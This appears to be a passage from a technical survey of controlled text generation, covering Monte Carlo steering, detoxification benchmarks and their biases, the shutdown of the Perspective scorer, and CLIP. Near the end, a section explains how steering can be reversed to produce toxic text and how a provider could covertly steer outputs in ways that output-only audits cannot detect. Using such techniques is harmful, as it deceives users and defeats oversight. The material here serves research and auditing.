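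Results were weaker for a reward that is harder to predict. When the aim was helpful and harmless replies, with a larger PaLM 2 model as judge, token-by-token control helped little. Blockwise control helped substantially but did not match best-of-n, and the same was true for summaries. The prefix scorers' less accurate predictions probably explain much of this. The original reward model, which best-of-n uses directly, matched people's preferences between pairs of replies 71% of the time, while the prefix scorers did so only 63% of the time. Smaller blocks also gave a worse trade-off than blocks of 32 tokens, the largest size tested.

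In these comparisons, Mudgal and colleagues plotted upper bounds on the divergence for best-of-n and blockwise control, but not for every method, so the true trade-offs for these two may be better than their curves suggest.

The prefix scorer also worked with two larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, and performed about as well as best-of-n. When the scorer was used with a model already fine-tuned with DPO, eight candidates per block gave about the same trade-off as 32 with the original model.

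### Editing a finished draft

Mix and Match (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) starts with a whole sequence and changes it one token at a time. It uses BERT, a masked language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, to generate candidate changes and help score them. It has no left-to-right base model.

The method gives each text $X$ an energy, a weighted sum of scores in which lower is better:

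$$E(X) = E_{\text{BERT}}(X) + \alpha\, E_{\text{attribute}}(X) + \beta\, E_{\text{change}}(X)$$

The first term measures fluency. The second is $-\ln p(a \mid X)$ from an ordinary classifier. The third, used only for rewriting, counts the tokens that differ from the original. The aim is to sample texts with probability proportional to $e^{-E(X)}$. This is the product from the first section, with BERT in place of the base model and $\alpha$ as the control strength.

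At each step, the program hides one token at random and draws a replacement from BERT's predictions. It accepts the new text $\bar X$ by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{e^{-E(\bar X)}\; p_{\text{BERT}}(x_i \mid \text{rest})}{e^{-E(X)}\; p_{\text{BERT}}(\bar x_i \mid \text{rest})}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the old token and $\bar x_i$ the new one. Suppose BERT gives "cold" a probability of 0.10 in "The soup was cold" and "superb" 0.02, and that "superb" lowers the energy by 1. The ratio is $e \times 0.10 / 0.02$, about 13.6, so the program always accepts the change. It would accept the reverse change only 7% of the time. The BERT probabilities correct for the fact that BERT suggests "cold" five times as often as "superb".

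The classifier scores only complete texts, so it doesn't have to predict how a partial text will continue. However, the method is slow, because the program goes through all the positions 8 to 15 times, making up to 300 proposals for a text of 20 tokens, and computing the fluency score requires hiding each position in turn. Mireshghallah and colleagues report 8 seconds for such a text, compared with 0.4 for FUDGE and 16 for PPLM. The user must also fix the length in advance.

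In a test of sentiment control against PPLM, Mix and Match had better control at every length, but its advantage in fluency disappeared in longer texts:

| Length in tokens | Right sentiment | Right sentiment, PPLM | Found more fluent by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 65.1% | 58.0% | 71.1% |
| 20 | 65.9% | 57.6% | 62.9% |
| 50 | 68.6% | 60.7% | 46.7% |

These accuracies come from an external classifier. The classifier that guided the edits put 94% to 96% of the same texts in the right class, so much of the apparent control did not carry over to the external one. In topic control, annotators found Mix and Match more fluent than FUDGE in 63.5% of comparisons, but FUDGE used more topic words (1.45 against 1.21 on the test's scale).

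The method suits rewriting better, because many sentences need only small changes. In one review, it changed "good selection" and "reasonable prices" to "poor selection" and "high prices". On restaurant and shop reviews, the more cautious setting changed 1.8 tokens on average and reached the target sentiment 82.9% of the time. An older system trained for the task changed 3.7 tokens and reached 80.2%. The results for formal rewriting mean little, because the external classifier labelled only 9% of human-written formal references as formal.

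### Following several partial drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo, the alternative to FUDGE in the work on grammar control, can drop a partial draft that has become hard or impossible to finish within the constraints. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, show why this helps with a rule that no word may have more than five letters. Token masking, the usual way to enforce such a rule, removes only the tokens that would break it immediately. After "The Fed says", masking produced "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Masking allowed "mortg" because it has only five letters, but completing the word would break the rule.

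Suppose a program is writing four drafts under this rule. In each round it does three things:

1. **Extend.** It adds one permitted token to each draft.
2. **Weight.** It multiplies each draft's weight by the total probability that the base model gave to permitted tokens at that point.
3. **Resample.** It draws four drafts from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and then makes the weights equal again.

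With invented probabilities and equal starting weights, one round looks like this:

| Draft so far | Token added | Permitted probability | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed says it will buy | more | 0.90 | 2.11 |
| The Fed says the cost of a fixed mortg | . | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The Fed says rates may | rise | 0.80 | 1.88 |
| The Fed says US infl | - | 0.002 | 0.005 |

A typical result is two copies of the first draft, two of the third, and none of the drafts that ended in "mortg" and "infl". In the next round, the model samples tokens separately for each copy, so the copies diverge.

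Token masking alone cannot make this correction. After "mortg" it rescales the few permitted tokens until they add up to 1, and the fact that they had only a thousandth of the probability is lost. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps that number as a weight. For a scorer with graded ratings $s$, the factor at each step is

$$L(x_{1:i-1}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{1:i-1})\, \frac{s(x_{1:i-1}, v)}{s(x_{1:i-1})}$$

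This is the normalising constant of token-by-token reweighting. If the ratings were exact forecasts, it would be 1 at every step and all drafts would have equal weights. When the forecasts are wrong, the weights correct for the errors, as long as the last step uses the score of the finished text. With enough drafts, the results then approach the intended distribution even if the forecasts are poor.

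Resampling also reduces variety, because it replaces some drafts with copies of others. Many programs therefore resample only when the effective number of drafts, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, falls below a threshold. In the example, this number is 2.0 out of four. Lew and colleagues instead extend each draft in several ways and then choose a smaller set without duplicates. They also store the computation for shared prefixes, so their method needs a similar amount of computation to beam search.

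Beam search looks for the most probable text, which favours short completions. Lew and colleagues found that a wide beam completed "The Fed says" with "no". LLaMA 7B gives that completion a probability of about 8 in a million, which is still higher than that of any single long completion. Sequential Monte Carlo samples completions instead of searching for the most probable one, so long completions keep their combined share of the probability. Evolutionary prompt search, like sequential Monte Carlo, copies good candidates and drops bad ones, but it usually looks for the best candidate. Lew and colleagues gave demonstrations but no benchmark scores.

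### Learning which partial drafts are promising

A permitted-token check works for spelling or grammar, but an attribute such as sentiment may only become clear at the end of the text. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, therefore learn the intermediate ratings, which they call twist functions. The ideal twist function is the forecast that FUDGE is trained to approximate. Their contrastive training method raises the ratings of prefixes from approximate samples of the target distribution and lowers the ratings of prefixes that are currently rated too highly.

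In a test on a rare event, a small model trained on children's stories had to write stories that a classifier was more than 99% sure were toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of drafts for one success. Drawing drafts from the base model and weighting them only at the end generally produced no such stories. With resampling guided by the learned ratings, the drafts eventually came close to the exact distribution. Also using the ratings to choose tokens reduced the number of drafts needed by orders of magnitude, and resampling then made no clear difference.

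Zhao and colleagues also measured how far single drafts, without resampling, were from the target distribution. The figures are KL divergences from the target, not from the base model, so lower is better:

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive forecast | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.9 |
| FUDGE-style forecast | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuning with PPO | 0.98 | 1.04 | 19.4 |
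| Fine-tuning with DPG | 1.09 | 0.72 | 13.3 |

In the gap task, the model had to write 15 tokens that led into a given ten-token continuation. The contrastive forecast was much better than FUDGE's on all three tasks, so part of the difference between FUDGE and exact sampling comes from how FUDGE learns its forecast. The contrastive forecast did not consistently beat fine-tuning.

### Programs as scorers

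Some scorers are ordinary programs, which need no training but may be slow. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) use fast grammar checks to restrict which tokens the model can write, and slower checks, such as running unfinished code, only to change the weights of the drafts. When the model writes Python, they compare drafts after each complete line, because a half-written line can't run.

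They tested this with ten drafts on four tasks, using Llama 3 70B for data science and versions of Llama 3.1 8B for the rest. The middle column uses the same checks but applies the weights only to finished drafts:

| Task | Base model | Weights at the end | With resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal formally | 0.063 | 0.257 | 0.419 |
| Designing drug-like molecules | 0.132 | 0.404 | 0.577 |
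| Python for data science | 0.213 | 0.346 | 0.407 |
| Database queries in SQL | 0.531 | 0.618 | 0.620 |

The figures are accuracies, except for molecules, where they are a drug-likeness score from 0 to 1. Resampling helped on every task but SQL. On three of the four tasks, resampling with a tenth as many drafts did at least as well as weighting at the end. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Loula and colleagues found that the small models with these checks outperformed models more than eight times larger on three tasks. Only the small models had a checking program, so this comparison shows the value of the checks more than that of sampling alone.

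Checking every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 is slow, even when each check is fast. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) applies rejection sampling to single tokens. It draws a token from the base model and checks it. If the token breaks the rule, the method removes it from the candidates and draws again. This gives the same distribution as full masking but typically checks only two or three tokens.

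This leaves the permitted probability unknown, and sequential Monte Carlo needs it for the weights. The program therefore keeps drawing until it finds a second valid token, and estimates the probability as

$$\hat L = \frac{1 - \psi}{m + 1}$$

where $m$ is the total number of rejected tokens and $\psi$ is the combined probability of those rejected before the first valid one. A single estimate can be far off, but the average is correct, which is enough for the weights to work.

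Lipkin and colleagues compared several approaches on Llama 3.1 8B models. The one that checks finished texts drew ten drafts, and their full method used five:

| Task | Base model | Checking tokens, one draft | Checking finished drafts | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| JSON documents | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.903 |
| Planning goals | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.528 |
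| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.568 |
| Text patterns | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.781 | 0.990 |

For SQL, checking finished drafts did almost as well as the full method and took about half as long (2.8 seconds versus 5.3). For planning goals, the full method was faster and far more accurate. For molecules and text patterns, one draft with token checks was enough, because those checks allow a prefix only if it has a valid completion. In the pattern task, drawing and checking tokens took 0.13 seconds per text, while masking the whole vocabulary took 6.91.

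Researchers have since extended sequential Monte Carlo to other settings. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses it to sample from combinations of language models. According to *LatticeBridge* (2026), that method compares texts character by character, which avoids the vocabulary mismatch that limits GeDi and DExperts. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses a reward to guide the drafts without training a twist function. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies learned ratings to diffusion models, including those that generate text.

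### Access, computation and failures

| Method | Access to the base model | Computation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Finished samples | n full drafts, all in parallel | No draft has a rare attribute |
| Blockwise control | Samples that continue a given prefix | About n full drafts, in rounds | A bad early choice is permanent |
| Mix and Match | None; uses BERT instead | Hundreds of edits, one after another | Long texts lose fluency |
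| Sequential Monte Carlo | Samples from a prefix, often with token probabilities | Several drafts and repeated scoring | All drafts descend from one early prefix |

Like best-of-n, blockwise control needs only samples, but the interface must also let the user supply the beginning of a response. A 300-token response would take ten rounds with blocks of 32 tokens. Sequential Monte Carlo one token at a time would take 300, and Lew and colleagues considered this impractical through OpenAI's interface because every request had to resend the whole text.

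Improving how drafts are generated is more effective than generating more of them. Loula and colleagues note that if drafts are weighted only at the end, the number needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that produces the drafts. A divergence of 3 requires roughly 20 drafts, and a divergence of 7 requires more than 1,000. Resampling reduces this number, but the choice of tokens still matters. Lipkin and colleagues compared their method with ordinary sequential Monte Carlo, which drew tokens from the base model and checked them afterwards. On molecules and text patterns, their method did better with one draft than the ordinary version did with tens of drafts.

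## Reducing toxic text

A toxicity classifier scores text for something the user wants to avoid, so the program has to favor low scores, not high ones as it does when steering toward a topic or sentiment.

Methods that multiply probabilities, such as FUDGE and GeDi, use the probability that the text is *not* toxic, $1 - p(\text{toxic} \mid x)$. Dividing by the toxicity rating would work less well. If two harmless words have ratings of 0.001 and 0.01, multiplying their probabilities by 0.999 and 0.99 hardly changes their relative chances, but dividing by the ratings would make the first word ten times more likely relative to the second.

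Methods that add a score to the logits can reduce toxicity by subtracting a toxicity score instead. RAD can use $\mathrm{softmax}(z - \beta\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the toxicity rating. Rewarding $1 - \rho$ gives the same result, because the constant cancels in the softmax. DExperts uses a model trained on toxic comments as its anti-expert, PPLM follows the gradient that lowers the toxicity score, and best-of-n keeps the draft with the lowest rating.

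### How RealToxicityPrompts measures toxicity

Most of these methods are evaluated with the same test, from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). It relies on the Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

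Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each one in half. The first halves became the prompts. About 22,000 of them score at least 0.5 and count as toxic. The model continues each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores every continuation. With $s_{ij}$ as the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and $N$ prompts, the two measures are

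$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \le 25} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j \le 25} s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right]$$

The second is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For GPT-2 small, it was 88% with toxic prompts and 48% with non-toxic ones. GPT-3, which is far larger, did about the same (87% and 50%).

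Both measures depend only on the most toxic of 25 continuations, so they are highly sensitive to the number generated. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 48% would mean that only about 2.6% of continuations were toxic. Gehman and colleagues reported that PPLM reduced the toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts from GPT-2's 48% to 17%. But they generated only ten continuations per prompt with PPLM, because each took 14 seconds, against 0.2 for GPT-2. With ten, GPT-2's figure would have been between 23% and 48%, depending on how unevenly the risk is spread across prompts. PPLM's real effect was therefore probably smaller than the published one.

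Perspective's scores also only approximate human judgment. Three of the researchers rated 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. Their judgments agreed with Perspective's 88% of the time for the web documents and 80% for the GPT-2 outputs.

### Published results on GPT-2

The table shows results for GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, or 1,000 for PPLM. Liu and colleagues scored the texts behind the first four rows with the 2021 version of Perspective. For *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD), Deng and Raffel rescored the older methods' texts in May and June 2023 and scored RAD's texts at the same time. RAD chose among 20 candidate tokens at each step.

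| Method | Max. toxicity, 2021 | Toxicity prob., 2021 | Max. toxicity, 2023 | Toxicity prob., 2023 | Perplexity | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 0.384 | 25.7% | 25.5 or 11.3 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 0.376 | 24.0% | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 0.242 | 5.5% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 0.201 | 2.1% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| RAD, β = 30 | – | – | 0.211 | 2.6% | 12.7 | 0.84 |
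| RAD, β = 100 | – | – | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 0.83 |
| RAD, β = 300 | – | – | 0.099 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.78 |

PPLM hardly reduced toxicity here, which fits its inconclusive results on ordinary prompts in its own small test. GeDi and DExperts reduced it a great deal under both versions of the scorer, and DExperts raised perplexity less. RAD reached the lowest toxicity, and its control strength could be set to make the text either less toxic or more varied.

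It is harder to tell whether RAD's text is also more fluent, because its perplexities are not comparable with those of DExperts. Liu and colleagues report a perplexity of 25.5 for GPT-2, while Deng and Raffel report 11.3 and took the older methods' perplexities from earlier papers. RAD's perplexity is also low partly because it samples from only 20 tokens. At β = 10, increasing this to 50 tokens raised perplexity from 12.5 to 16.9 and barely changed toxicity.

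Avoiding toxicity seems to be easier than producing a particular sentiment, probably because text can be non-toxic in many ways. An anti-expert alone hardly worked for turning negative openings positive, but it reduced the probability of toxicity to 19.1% under the 2021 scorer, slightly better than GeDi. Liu and colleagues got DExperts to roughly GeDi's level with only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training.

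Annotators also compared random pairs of continuations for 120 prompts. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and equally fluent. The automatic measure showed a larger difference, falling from 52.0% to 12.8%, because it counts the worst of 25 continuations. A single random continuation from GPT-2 is rarely toxic, so most pairs leave little room for improvement.

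RAD also worked on larger models, though less well, possibly because its scorer splits text into tokens differently than they do. At β = 100, it reduced the toxicity probability from 21.2% to 7.2% for LLaMA 7B and from 21.5% to 8.1% for LLaMA 65B, compared with a reduction to 0.5% for GPT-2 large. All these scores come from the 2023 version of Perspective.

### Tests on newer models

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran several methods with one version of Perspective and added their own, called TIDE. TIDE leaves the next-token probabilities alone and changes the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model:

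1. The model continues the prompt, and Perspective scores the continuation.
2. The program adds random noise to the embeddings several times and scores the continuation that each noisy version produces.
3. It averages the noise vectors, weighting each by how much it changed the score.
4. It moves the embeddings a small step in the direction that lowers toxicity, and repeats until the score falls below 0.5.

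Let $\Phi(X)$ be the toxicity of the continuation from embeddings $X$, $U_i$ the noise and $\mu$ its size. Step 3 then computes

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

TIDE estimates a gradient without backpropagation, so it is gradient-free in the sense used here. The changes are so small that each vector still decodes to its original token, which leaves the prompt's text unchanged.

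The main test used 1,199 of the hardest prompts, with three continuations each. The temperature was 0.1, which makes the model choose its most probable token nearly every time. The results for GPT-2 large were:

| Method | Max. toxicity | At least one toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.2 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0% | 7.5 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.5 |
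| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.2 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.5 |

DExperts did better than GeDi in the older tests but much worse here, possibly because of the low temperature. Before it applies the contrast, DExperts discards every token outside the top 90% of the base model's probability mass, which at this temperature may leave only one or two tokens. Saglam and Kalogerias give a similar explanation for why SASA, a 2025 method that also adjusts token probabilities, barely changed GPT-2's toxicity in this test.

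TIDE's 0.3% is less impressive than it looks, because TIDE searches until Perspective's score is below 0.5 and the same score measures the final toxicity. In a further test with a different classifier, TIDE still had lower toxicity than the alternatives at similar perplexity. However, TIDE is slow, taking roughly nine seconds compared with one for RAD.

Saglam and Kalogerias also tested TIDE on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 2 2B without safety training. They compared it only with RAD and SASA, because the other methods depend on components built for GPT-2. TIDE again had the best trade-off between toxicity and perplexity.

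Small open models can still produce toxic text after safety training. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) gave four instruction-following models prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. The share of toxic responses ranged from 33.7% (Llama 3.2 3B) to 39.5% (Llama 3.1 8B). The researchers chose ToxiGen as a stress test, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use, and the models date from 2024. The results also provide little evidence about the strongest commercial models, whose interfaces don't offer the access that TIDE and RAD need.

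### Are the remaining high scores real?

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) found that selecting among drafts works well. It compared PPLM with a simple filter on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The filter generated up to four drafts, stopping as soon as a separate toxicity classifier scored one below 0.01. If none did, it returned the least toxic draft by the classifier's score. For non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 44% without steering, 25% with PPLM and 5% with the filter. Combining PPLM and the filter with a model trained on filtered text lowered it to 1%.

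Welbl and colleagues then checked whether people agreed with such low figures. At least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations per method. Because high scores had become rare, the researchers included extra high-scoring texts and corrected for this in the averages. After strong detoxification, most texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 were not toxic according to the annotators.

This is partly expected when toxic text becomes rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scorer flags 30 toxic texts and 10 harmless ones, so three-quarters of the flagged texts are toxic. If steering works and removes 27 of the toxic texts but none of the harmless ones, only 3 of the remaining 13 flagged texts are toxic.

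Human raters also found less toxicity on average, broadly in line with the drop in Perspective's scores. The false alarms are more of a problem when comparing methods that already score very low. Once most alarms are false, a further reduction may only mean that the model avoids harmless text that the scorer wrongly flags. For instance, the difference under the 2023 scorer between 2.1% for DExperts and 0.5% for RAD may not reflect a difference that people would notice.

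The false alarms also follow a pattern. In the output of the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

### What steering removes along with toxicity

Welbl and colleagues measured how training on filtered text affects coverage, meaning how well a model predicts text about or by different groups. They used the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Filtering raised the loss for every group, but more for text about female actors than male actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, although the model trained without filtering had predicted that text best.

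These results are for models trained on filtered data, which were never trained on the removed text. Steering doesn't remove what the model has learned. Selecting among drafts raised the loss by only 0.09 to 0.13 per token, and by similar amounts for all groups.

However, Welbl and colleagues show that a small increase proves little. Suppose a filter accepts each text $x$ with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. The filtered probability $q(x)$ is then at least $\varepsilon\, p(x)$, so for a text of $n$ tokens

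$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln q(x) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n}\ln p(x) + \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 tokens, the last term is 0.046, so a filter could reject 99% of texts that mention women while raising the loss on those texts by less than 0.05 per token.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 medium: PPLM, GeDi, selection among ten drafts, and further training on non-toxic text. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

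Stronger steering widened the gap in perplexity between dialects. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's control strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. They used a strength of 0.3 in the main comparison because GeDi's recommended strength of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite.

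Perplexity on existing tweets measures how unlikely a steered model is to write such text, but not how well it responds to someone who writes that way. To test the responses, Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had crowdworkers compare the continuations with GPT-2's. All the methods reduced toxicity, but they also changed the topic more often when the prompt was in African-American English. When judging topic, workers preferred GeDi's continuation only half as often for these prompts as for White-aligned ones. The exact differences are uncertain because the study used 100 prompts for four methods, but their direction matches Welbl and colleagues' loss measurements.

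Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments mention minorities because they attack them. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect or the mention as a sign of toxicity, and steering with that classifier carries the bias into the generated text. DExperts and RAD were trained on the same collection of labelled comments, so they may well have the same bias, although RAD used graded labels instead of yes-or-no ones.

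Welbl and colleagues' results also suggest that detoxification benefits both groups of speakers. On a scale from 0 to 1, human-rated toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned prompts, with 100 samples per setting. Human raters saw similar toxicity in both dialects, while Perspective gave the African-American continuations clearly higher toxicity scores both before and after detoxification. Neither group of researchers considers the harm unavoidable. Better labels would reduce it, but Xu and colleagues point out that they can cost more to collect.

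### A scorer that changes and then closes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without letting researchers keep using an old version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) examined how this affected published results and warned against comparing scores across studies. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. It also reports that rescoring changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used collection of language-model benchmarks.

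The GPT-2 results above show the same effect. Switching to the newer scorer alone halved unsteered GPT-2's toxicity probability, from 52.0% to 25.7%. Comparing GPT-2's 2023 figure with GeDi's 2021 figure would therefore suggest that GeDi achieves almost nothing. The order of the four older methods did not change, however, so scoring all texts with the same version solves much of the problem. This does not work for models trained directly on Perspective's scores, because a different version would have produced a different model.

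Hartmann and colleagues also object that the same scorer often labels the training data and grades the output, which hides its errors. They name DExperts as an example, but Liu and colleagues trained its experts on human labels. Those labels are less closely tied to the scorer, although the comments came from a Jigsaw competition and the labels probably reflect a similar idea of toxicity.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will shut down on December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February and offers no help with moving to another tool.

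Researchers have no agreed replacement. Hartmann and colleagues assess the main candidates:

| Tool | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open-source, so researchers can keep a fixed version | Trained on Jigsaw's data; rates profanity as toxic regardless of intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free | The model behind the name can change, as Perspective's did |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open weights; users write their own definition of harm | Results depend on a prompt that studies rarely track by version |

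Some researchers have already switched to Detoxify. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), which edits part of the model's internal space, uses it to score continuations of RealToxicityPrompts. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which rewrites the training data, also uses it to score outputs. Detoxify makes new studies easier to repeat, but it was trained on comments similar to those used for DExperts and RAD, so the bias in the labels remains. Its scores also can't be compared with Perspective's.

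Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but only as a fixed reference for historical comparison, so they can't be used to score a new method's output. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, reported alongside scores from calibrated open classifiers. A fair comparison with the methods from 2020 to 2023 will now require rescoring those methods' texts with the new tool.

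### Reversed and hidden steering

Methods that steer a model away from toxic text can also steer it towards toxic text. In DExperts, this only requires swapping the expert and the anti-expert. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use any method of this kind to generate hateful text automatically. Gehman and colleagues measured the effect of a related technique, further training. When they trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents, its toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts rose from 48% to 77%.

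Saglam and Kalogerias note that reversing TIDE's direction would produce highly toxic continuations. They doubt this would help an attacker much, because they designed TIDE for models that merely continue text. Their doubt is reasonable for TIDE as they tested it, but the reversed scorer works on any model that gives the attacker the necessary access.

A provider can also steer a model without telling its users. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that the output alone cannot reveal this. Let $P(w \mid x)$ be the base model's next-token distribution and $Q(w \mid x)$ any other distribution that gives no probability to tokens the base model rules out. The provider adds $\lambda s(w)$ to the logits, with

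$$s(w) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{Q(w \mid x)}{P(w \mid x)}$$

This multiplies each probability by $Q/P$, so the result is exactly $Q$. A different model could have learned $Q$ in training, without steering. Both systems would produce the same text with the same probabilities, so nobody could tell them apart with any number of test questions.

If a model recommends brands A and B equally often, its provider can raise A's share to 70% by multiplying A's probability by 1.4 and B's by 0.6. An auditor who asks thousands of questions can discover that the model recommends A more often, but not whether the cause is training, hidden instructions or steering.

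The proof is short, and Camargo calls it deliberately simple. It applies to an observer who sees only the output. Someone with access to the model's weights, the unsteered probabilities or the provider's servers may be able to find the cause.

The rest of the paper is argument. Camargo uses the term "Probability Placement" for hidden commercial steering in an assistant that appears neutral, and describes how governments could similarly impose political steering. Camargo cites methods such as PPLM and FUDGE as evidence that this is feasible, along with watermarking, which slightly shifts token probabilities so that software can later recognise machine-written text. Camargo acknowledges that the paper gives no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its models for political or commercial purposes.

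Camargo also argues that users should be able to tell when payment influences a recommendation, and that auditors should examine the whole deployed system, not just the model. One proposal is to have secure hardware sign a record of the model and steering rules that produced an answer. This record could prove which rules the provider used, but people would still have to decide whether those rules were acceptable.

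## Scoring text against an image with CLIP

The scorers described so far rate text by itself. A scorer that rates how well text fits an image can let a language model describe images even if it was trained only on text. Most work of this kind uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

### How CLIP compares images and texts

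CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector $f$ and the text vector $g$:

$$\cos(f, g) = \frac{f \cdot g}{\lVert f \rVert\, \lVert g \rVert}$$

Radford and colleagues trained both encoders together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes 32,768 pairs and compares every image with every text. Of the roughly 1.07 billion combinations, only 32,768 are real pairs. Training raises the cosine for these and lowers it for the rest. With $s_{jk} = \cos(f_j, g_k)/\tau$ for image $j$ and text $k$, the loss for $N$ pairs is

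$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{jk}}} + \ln\frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{kj}}}\right]$$

The first term rewards picking the right text for each image, and the second the right image for each text. The temperature $\tau$ is learned but can't fall below 0.01. At that value, a difference of 0.01 between two cosines changes the odds by a factor of 2.7.

### Two ways to turn scores into probabilities

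The two terms of the loss correspond to two different probabilities. One compares candidate texts for a single image, and the other compares images for a single text:

$$P(T \mid I) = \frac{e^{s(I,T)}}{\sum_{T'} e^{s(I,T')}} \qquad\qquad P(I \mid T) = \frac{e^{s(I,T)}}{\sum_{I'} e^{s(I',T)}}$$

They can rank the same texts differently. Suppose, with invented cosines and a temperature of 0.01, that the target is a photo of a zebra and the only other image is a photo of a horse:

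| Text | Cosine, zebra photo | Cosine, horse photo | P(text given zebra photo) | P(zebra photo given text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lovely photo | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| A zebra | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.9997 |

Comparing texts favours "A lovely photo", which fits both pictures well. Comparing images favours "A zebra", because it tells the two pictures apart.

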